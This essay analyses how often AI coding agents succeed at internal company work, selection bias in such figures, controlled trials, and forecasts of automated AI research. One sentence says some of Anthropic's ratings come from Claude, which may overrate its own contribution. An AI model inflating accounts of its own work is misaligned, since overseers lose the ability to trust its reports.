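In November, OpenAI used an updated method and reported how often agents finished tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI also estimated success rates by kind of work for August 1 to October 18. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models and delivers their answers to users.

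An agent monitoring a training run can often spot a problem by reading the measurements the run continuously produces, such as the model's error. Tests give much poorer feedback on serving code, which has to cope with live traffic. The gap therefore fits the view that agents do best with good feedback, although monitoring a run may not involve writing much code.

A job with a higher success rate can still be riskier to delegate, because failures do more harm in some jobs than in others. Suppose a piece of serving code takes an engineer three hours to write, while writing a request and checking the agent's work takes half an hour. If a failed attempt takes no extra time, delegating saves time on average whenever the chance of success is above 0.5/3, or about 17%. At 25%, it saves an average of 15 minutes per task. A 79% success rate at monitoring might be too low to leave an agent alone with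 an expensive training run, because a missed problem could waste days of computing.

OpenAI's researchers find agents valuable at their current success rates. The company asked 101 people what they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 3.1 in mid-August. But running time measures activity, and according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI had not shown that 3.1 times as much running time produces 3.1 times as much science.

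In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about "AI slop" (careless machine-made work) and criticized the agents' research judgment. A task can count as a success even if a colleague has to clean up such work afterward. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited people, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

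Agents seem to be better at troubleshooting. In the September report, OpenAI describes teams that held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Several saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in a main internal help channel, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where those requests had gone. The evidence is partly anecdotal, but these declines would be hard to explain if agents gave poor help. The work also involved private infrastructure, which a model could have learned little about from public code. But a broken experiment gives quick feedback, because the researcher can rerun it to see whether it works.

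### Length or kind of work?

Work on serving code may have a low success rate partly because the tasks are longer. Checking on a training run might take a person a few minutes, while changing a serving system might take days. The estimates for the two time bands give a rough idea of how much of the low rate could be due to task length.

METR's time-horizon curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon h and the steepness β, so two data points determine it. If typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the bands' geometric midpoints), October's success rates of 46% and 35% give h = 2.2 hours and β = 0.66. On that curve, agents would succeed at 79% of tasks that take a person 18 minutes and 25% of tasks that take nearly 12 hours.

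Length alone could therefore explain the gap if monitoring tasks typically took 18 minutes and serving tasks 12 hours. Eighteen minutes is plausible for checking on a training run, but 12 hours seems long for a typical job a researcher gives an agent. The kind of work probably matters too, although a curve drawn through two points is too uncertain to show how much. A better test would compare monitoring and serving tasks of the same length.

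The curve is also unusually flat. The 80% horizon is 16 minutes, about an eighth of the 50% horizon, compared with the usual sixth to a quarter. When the curve is flat, task length predicts an agent's success less well, so other differences, such as missing information or poor feedback, may matter more. But bad estimates of human time could also flatten the curve, since a half-hour job filed under "two to four hours" makes long tasks look easier than they are.

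Google's figures also show agents failing at quite short tasks. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes data on how Google's own staff use AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares Google's and OpenAI's data with a horizon of 26.7 hours extrapolated from benchmark scores. That is 177 times Google's internal 80% horizon and 133 times OpenAI's, so the internal horizons are about 9 minutes for Google and 12 minutes for OpenAI. OpenAI's figure is close to the 16 minutes from the curve.

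At Google, agents failed at about one in five real tasks that would take a person nine minutes. Few tasks that short are hard because of their size. Some requests may have left out information the agent needed, and others may have been impossible, such as a request to fix a fault that was in another team's system. Benchmark makers try to remove impossible tasks, but employees can't always recognize them in advance. The difference between 9 and 12 minutes is weak evidence of which company has better agents, because employees at the two companies give agents different work.

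Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Agents were taking over some components of the work, but people remained involved. We would expect this if agents succeed often at some steps and rarely at others, because the slowest necessary step limits the speed of the whole project.

### Who decides what agents do

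These success rates cover only the tasks that people chose to delegate. That choice alone could give two equally hard kinds of work very different success rates.

Suppose a company has 100 monitoring tasks and 100 serving tasks, and half of each group is easy and half is hard. In both groups, agents succeed at 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. Researchers delegate nearly all the routine monitoring but investigate most of the strange cases themselves. Serving engineers do the easy changes themselves, because they already have the code open, and send agents the problems they are stuck on.

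| | Easy tasks delegated | Hard tasks delegated | Expected successes | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 50 | 10 | 47 of 60 | 78% |
| Serving | 10 | 50 | 19 of 60 | 32% |
| Either kind, if people delegated everything | 50 | 50 | 55 of 100 | 55% |

The measured rates are 46 points apart, even though the agents are equally good at both kinds of work. Selection could also hide a real difference. If engineers delegated only the easiest serving tasks, serving could look as easy as monitoring.

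Changes in success rates over time have the same problem. Suppose agents always finish 60% of well-defined tasks and 10% of vague ones. If 26% of delegated tasks were well defined in March, the overall success rate would be 23%. If researchers learned what agents are good at, and 72% of delegated tasks were well defined by October, the rate would be 46%, even though the agents had not improved. OpenAI reported these two success rates for tasks of two to four hours.

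The overall success rate can also stay flat while agents improve. If agents improved from 60% to 80% on well-defined tasks and from 10% to 30% on vague ones, while the share of well-defined tasks fell from 60% to 20%, the overall rate would stay at 40%. Better agents encourage people to delegate harder work, which hides some of the improvement.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so its figures do not isolate changes in ability. The work did change from January to September, with contributions to safety and alignment research growing by 77%. OpenAI links this growth to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of a security incident in July. Users outside the company have also started requesting larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request for work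 that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

Selection alone could explain the doubling at OpenAI only if the mix of tasks had changed within seven months as drastically as it does in the example. That seems unlikely, particularly since agents also improved on fixed benchmarks over the same period. Better agents probably account for much of the increase. The gap between monitoring and serving is harder to interpret because no fixed benchmark covers both jobs.

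A company could remove most of the selection bias by giving agents a random sample of all its tasks, including those that people would normally keep for themselves. A sample of 100 tasks of each kind would easily be enough to confirm a gap as large as the one between 79% and 25%, because the margin of error on each success rate would be at most about 10 percentage points.

Anthropic estimates what share of all its AI research and development Claude leads. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In one case, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

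Anthropic's measure also counts the work that people keep for themselves. If agents succeeded at 79% of delegated tasks but people delegated only a tenth of the work, OpenAI's kind of measure would show 79%, while Anthropic's would show about 8%. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they take people, so one 40-hour task counts as much as 80 half-hour ones. Some of the ratings come from Claude, which may overrate its own contribution.

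### What controlled trials add

These figures don't measure how much time agents save, because a person can spend more time writing requests and checking and fixing the agent's work than its successes save. The usual way to measure time saved is a randomized trial. Developers list the tasks they plan to do, and researchers randomly decide for each task whether AI is allowed. With enough tasks, the two groups should be about equally hard, so a difference in average time is probably due to the AI.

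In early 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Those models are long out of date, but the setting is still instructive because people who know a project work on it much faster than newcomers do. A developer who can fix a bug in ten minutes has little time to save, and explaining the bug to an agent may take almost as long as fixing it.

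The 19% is also an average, which could hide large differences between kinds of work. If AI cut the time for half the work by 20% and increased it by 58% for the other half, the total time would still rise by 19%.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes its February 2026 follow-up, in which new data suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the raw data show, because some developers refused to take part or left out tasks when they expected AI to help a lot and did not want to risk having to do the work by hand.

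Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds four of the tasks where AI helps from the trial, the measured total would fall from 12 hours to 11, a saving of only 8%.

METR's trial lost tasks that people no longer wanted to do without agents, whereas company records leave out tasks that people don't trust agents to do, so the selection runs in opposite directions. Splitting the trial's remaining tasks by kind would not solve the problem, because a kind of work that agents handle very well could be almost absent from them.

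Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task misleading. If a task takes two hours by hand, three tasks take six hours. Three agents working in parallel might take three hours each, so each task looks 50% slower even though all three are finished in half the time. METR now considers this trial method unreliable and is exploring others, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

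Neither the 19% figure nor METR's summary of the follow-up breaks results down by kind of work, such as performance-critical code or design. The trials are therefore evidence about whether AI speeds up experienced developers overall, but they don't show which kinds of work it speeds up most.

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that used a different method. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment also measured how quickly models improve, which depends on computing power and ideas as well as on how fast people write software.

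## What uneven ability means for forecasts of automation

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast as before applies to clearly defined tasks. A forecast for software engineering as a whole also has to account for the work that agents do badly. If agents master that work a year or two later than the rest, their uneven ability only delays automation. But if the gap widens every year, dates based on the easy work could be far too early. Even a small amount of work that agents can't do may also slow down the rest.

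### From a gap to a delay

Suppose that agents' time horizon, the length of task they complete at a stated success rate, doubles every D months on easy work, and that their horizon on a harder kind of work is r times shorter. If both horizons grow at the same rate, agents reach any given level on the harder work later by

delay = D × log₂(r)

where log₂(r) is the number of doublings it takes to make up a factor of r. A horizon eight times shorter is three doublings behind, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

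Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the doubling time, D, is 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. For the ratio r, Naam compares the 80% horizon that benchmark scores predict for OpenAI's models with the one in the company's records of real work, and finds that the first is 33 times as long. That is about five doublings, so the delay is about 18 months, or between 11 and 25 months across METR's interval for D. Google's ratio of 41 gives a delay of 19 months.

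An error in r has a limited effect on the delay, because doubling r adds only one D. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's working times would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in r would change the delay by about four months. The delay is proportional to D, so an error in D changes it by the same percentage. The doubling time held up well in ErnestScribbler's checks, but one possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the true doubling time could differ from the estimate.

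The 18-month figure also depends on models improving at the same rate on both kinds of work, and on that rate lasting. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of the companies' computing budgets. The growth METR estimated in November is still as fast as the tenfold yearly growth described in that analysis.

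The calculation also assumes that the 80% and 50% time horizons grow at the same pace, because Naam's ratio is for 80% success and METR's doubling time is for 50%. This is true only if the curve of success against task length stays equally steep as agents improve.

Naam's ratio compares benchmark tasks with the mix of jobs that OpenAI's researchers delegate, not easy software work with hard software work. The delay for a particular kind of work, such as software architecture, could therefore be much longer or shorter. The benchmark time horizon is itself an estimate, converted from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. When Naam uses the best model of September 2026 instead of the models behind each company's data, the ratio for OpenAI rises from 33 to 133, which adds about seven months to the delay even though the kinds of work are the same.

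### Is the gap growing?

Naam argues that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, would predict.

If the horizon grows more slowly on hard work than on easy work, the delay formula is too optimistic. Suppose the horizon on hard work is 33 times shorter and doubles every 7.2 months, while the horizon on easy work doubles every 3.6 months. Agents would then need three years to reach the horizon on hard work that they have on easy work today. By then, their horizon on easy work would have doubled ten more times.

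The result depends heavily on which success rate one looks at, however. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's March estimates as well as its October ones gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On these figures, the 50% horizon grew only a little more slowly than METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Each curve is based on two points, and the 80% horizons are especially rough estimates because both lie far below the two-hour tasks where the data begin. But they show how Naam could be right about 80% success even if agents are improving quickly on long tasks.

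One possible reason is that some requests are impossible or lack essential information. If nobody could complete one request in six, an agent would have to succeed at 96% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would stay short for reasons mostly unrelated to its skill. Naam discusses this objection and two others: that ECI may be the wrong measure, and that Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, may be far ahead of the other companies. Changes in what people delegate also affect the trend.

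METR's own evidence favors a steadier gap. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving at similar rates on cheaper and costlier tasks, and METR's earlier study found the same for tidy and messy ones. But Naam complains that benchmarks favor clear-cut work because a program has to be able to mark it. Neither cost nor messiness quite measures that, since an expensive task can still have a clear score.

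METR's few judgment tasks can't settle the question yet. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but he said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### What a longer horizon measures

The delay formula treats every doubling of the horizon as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve, and their model predicted success better on tasks they had left out of the fit.

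The nearly flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes includes both of Naam's internal horizons, 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. If company work follows the same pattern, agents could go from 12 minutes to 30 with very little improvement, and the 18-month delay would shrink to about 13 months. But company work may not follow it, because the flat stretch could be a quirk of the tasks METR chose.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, but they found that it may not be a trend in task length as such. They gave each AI system an ability score that made no reference to hours, then rescaled the scores to fit METR's chart, and the two sets of points almost coincided. The steady growth therefore seems real, but converting it into hours is less reliable. It is safer to forecast that agents will keep improving than that they will complete month-long projects by a certain date.

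They also see no reason to expect tasks much longer than METR's current ones, which take up to about 30 hours, to follow the same trend. Difficulty could rise steeply at some length, perhaps where a project needs a sound architecture, or it could level off again.

Outside METR's software tasks, the time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak links between the two in METR's attempt to measure horizons for understanding videos and in a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which covered a broad range of economically useful tasks. The delay formula has little meaning for such work, because there is no clear horizon to compare if agents fail at five-minute jobs about as often as at five-hour ones.

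A roughly fixed delay is therefore a reasonable guess for software work that has a good check, even if the work is messy or long. For work without one, such as most design, nobody has measured progress for long enough to tell whether the delay is fixed or growing.

### How much the remaining work limits the whole

Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a program when one function gets faster, extends to a job with several kinds of work:

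overall speedup = 1 / Σ(share ÷ speedup)

Each share is the fraction of total time that a kind of work took before AI, and Σ means adding up the results for every kind. If 80% of the work goes 10 times faster and the other 20% goes no faster, the sum is 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28, and the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster.

Further progress on the easy work brings little. If the easy work went 100 times faster instead of 10, the whole job would go only 4.8 times faster, and further gains on the easy work could never push that past 5. Keeping the easy work at 10 times and doubling the speed of the hard fifth would raise the overall speedup from 3.6 to 5.6.

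Once the easy work goes 10 times faster, the hard fifth, which agents haven't sped up, would also take up 71% of the working day. Engineers might then correctly report that AI can't do most of their current job, even though they would be finishing 3.6 times as much work as before.

The last kind of work to be automated has an especially large effect on the overall speedup. If 95% of a job goes 100 times faster and the other 5% is unchanged, the whole job goes about 17 times faster. If the last 5% also goes 100 times faster, the whole job does too. Two forecasters could therefore agree about nearly every kind of work and still disagree by years about when AI could replace a whole team.

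A serious weakness of the formula is that it holds the shares fixed, when they reflect what people chose to build while code was expensive. Suppose a team finishes its usual 100 hours of work in 28 hours and spends the other 72 on small internal tools that agents can build 10 times faster. It would produce what used to take 820 hours, an 8.2-fold increase. But the extra tools are probably worth less than the original work, or the team would have built them before.

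Anthropic reports a similar figure for its own staff. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures quantity rather than quality.

Teams can also reorganize the hard work. If one engineer designs software twice as fast as the others but used to spend most of the week on routine code, that engineer could now do all the design. The hard fifth of the work would then go twice as fast, and the work as a whole 5.6 times as fast, even if the agents got no better at design.

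When agents can write code quickly, teams can replace some careful design with testing. A team that would once have argued for two days about how to lay out a program can have agents build both versions and compare them in a morning. This works best for mistakes that appear quickly. It would not have helped with the online shop's addresses, because both designs worked well on the first day.

AI can also create new work. If people spent 10 hours checking the agents' output for every 100 hours of the original job, the 3.6-fold speedup would fall to 2.6-fold. The formula is therefore more useful for finding which part of a job limits the overall speedup than for predicting how much a company will produce.

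### Adding up the missing skills

In 2025, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* tried to predict the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's time-horizon trend. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", dealt with unevenness directly. It first estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research engineering tasks that a program can score. It then added time for what such a system might still lack:

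- handling much longer tasks
- working in large, complicated code bases
- working without feedback that someone else has supplied
- managing several projects that affect one another
- the specialized skills of an AI company
- low enough cost and high enough speed
- anything else the benchmark had left out

Several of these gaps correspond to kinds of work that still give agents trouble. Listing them makes the forecast easier to criticize, because a reader who thinks poor feedback is a bigger obstacle can change the estimate for that gap and see how the forecast date changes. But the method assumes AI will eventually close every gap, and the forecasters had little data for estimating how long each would take. The list also can't include obstacles that nobody has noticed yet, so the catch-all item at the end is a guess about their total size.

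The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later based its forecasts mainly on time horizons. Its new milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The forecasters account for the difficulty of real work through the time horizon they require for this milestone. Kokotajlo cut that requirement from three years to one, at 80% success, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. Together with faster recent progress, it moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028.

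This requirement affects how much Naam's critique matters. A year is about 2,000 working hours. Agents would need six more doublings, or about 22 months, to reach that length from Naam's benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. They would need 13 doublings, or four years, to reach it from OpenAI's internal horizon of 12 minutes.

However, using the second figure without also changing the requirement would be unfair. One reason to require a year-long horizon on tidy benchmark tasks is that real work is harder, so requiring a year when the horizon is measured on real work would count that difficulty twice. Naam's data are strong evidence that benchmark horizons exaggerate what agents can do unaided at a company, but weaker evidence against a forecast that already allows for this, unless it allows too little.

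### Forecasting from the help people get

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in time horizons. It was unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. The group instead gave most weight to coding uplift, a measure of how many times faster AI makes the engineers at a leading company.

The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. It subtracts one because an uplift of one means that AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date in the spring of 2028.

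Uplift has an advantage over a benchmark because it covers everything the engineers do. If unclear requests or poor design waste their time, the measured uplift is lower. Halstead, one of the forecasters, points out that the trend should already reflect these problems, but that growth could slow if models' technical skill improves faster than their handling of these problems and the problems become the main obstacle.

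The group's full model includes this possibility as an adjustable "shape". In one version, the difficulty of coding tasks has a long tail, so AI can do most tasks long before it can do all of them. In another, automation comes nearly all at once. The model excludes the possibility that people will always be better at some important coding tasks, which the group considers unrealistic. That judgment seems right for the very long run, but it doesn't determine how long the tail is.

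The group estimated how fast uplift was growing from weak data, namely surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own speedup. The reported speedup rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is the median for 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable.

In a May review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey. It objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and noted earlier research on the difficulty of getting accurate answers to them. Kokotajlo treated METR's trial results, which included an uplift as low as 1.04, as something like a lower bound. If the true uplift in August was 1.2 instead of 2, the same calculation would give 33 months instead of 21.

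The group also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced those choices. At the time, they judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

### Doubled progress at Anthropic

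Three months later, the group changed its mind because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which examined how fast the company's models were improving on an internal version of ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI had caused the acceleration. METR estimated more broadly that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

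Outside readers cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

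*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't tell whether METR looked closely at slow, hard-to-check work. The public index can't fill that gap because it is built from benchmarks, which mostly reflect work that has a clear score.

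Mowshowitz, a commentator who expects rapid progress, also explains why people who see only public models might doubt the acceleration. Apart from one jump with the release of Claude Mythos, the public models are consistent with a steady pace of progress. The faster trend appears when METR includes models that Anthropic used internally.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubled progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. The argument has three steps:

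1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, progress depends on the square root of labor. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast.
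3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. After several months at the faster pace, the necessary speedup might be about 10.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speedup, of about 12 times. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR itself has doubts about such reports.

If researchers get through their old work 10 times faster, the share formula implies that the part AI hasn't accelerated originally took at most a tenth of their time. Choosing experiments and interpreting the results, which are hard to check, surely took more than that. Either AI is speeding up those judgments too, or researchers are replacing some of them with many cheap experiments, or the true speedup is less than tenfold.

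The economic model in Cotra's second step assumes that extra labor can make up for a shortage of computing power fairly easily. If researchers had to wait for each experiment to finish before planning the next, a tenfold increase in labor would help much less. Doubling the pace of progress would then take an even larger increase in labor, which would make it harder to believe that AI had caused the doubling.

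### The move to 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times the historical pace. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November. The forecasters concluded that the model had been wrong, but they were not sure why.

They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers without AI. Their methods give somewhat different dates:

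| What the method extrapolates | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| The growth in uplift with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Employees' estimates of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |

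The forecasters include hard-to-check work through "research taste", the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue, and they assume it rises steadily with other abilities. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste, but the tasks had answers that a program could verify. METR's staff judged the evaluations that models designed for them to be borderline at best, and OpenAI's researchers still complain about their agents' judgment.

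The dates in the table are also less independent than they look. METR's assessment was the biggest influence on the forecasters, and most of the methods use data from one company. If Anthropic's index exaggerates progress, or if something other than AI caused the acceleration, several of the dates would move together. The earliest date is also questionable because it comes from the model that had just failed to predict the acceleration. When the group also required the model to match an AI-driven speedup of only 1.2 in May, the dates became later.

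In the forecasters' defense, cautious predictions about measurable tasks have done badly in 2026. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at year-end would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. By early March, Cotra (2026) said in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast was much too conservative. METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a wide interval of 5 to 66 hours. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the subject closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

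Those misses show that skeptics should not count on benchmark progress slowing soon. They have little bearing on Naam's main argument that benchmark progress is a poor measure of progress at work.

### AI research and other software jobs

A forecast that is correct for AI research might still be a poor forecast for software jobs in general. People who write software at an AI company often use it themselves, so they can explain what they want and see within hours whether they got it. If an agent ruins an experiment, they can usually run it again. A programmer at a hospital supplier has to find out what nurses need, and isn't allowed to release anything until someone has approved the evidence that it is safe.

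The share formula gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose that agents make most of each job 10 times faster but do nothing for the rest, and that the shares are as follows:

| Job | Share that agents don't speed up | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tools for AI researchers | 10%, mostly judgment | 5.3 |
| Writing business software | 40%, mostly finding out what people want | 2.2 |
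| Writing software for car brakes | 60%, mostly safety evidence and review | 1.6 |

These shares are invented, and the order could be different. AI research also includes choosing research directions, which may be harder to automate than any part of writing ordinary business software. Much business software needs neither new ideas nor a safety certificate, and agents could take over simple projects like these before they can run a research program.

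Better AI also helps with some obstacles more than others. Agents can learn to ask better questions, but the accountant who knows about the row limit still has to find time to answer them. Agents can write the proof that a brake controller meets its specification, but a regulator has to decide whether to accept it.

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that a later milestone will arrive before 2028: AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. That would cover the technical side of every software job. It would not by itself change who is legally responsible for an aircraft, so AI could become able to write and check the aircraft's software well before an airline is allowed to rely on it to do so.

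Automating AI research could shorten some of these delays. If it halved the doubling time on every kind of work, a gap that now takes 18 months to close would take nine. But a certification process that takes two years because officials and engineers have to meet, read and agree would still take that long unless they changed the process.
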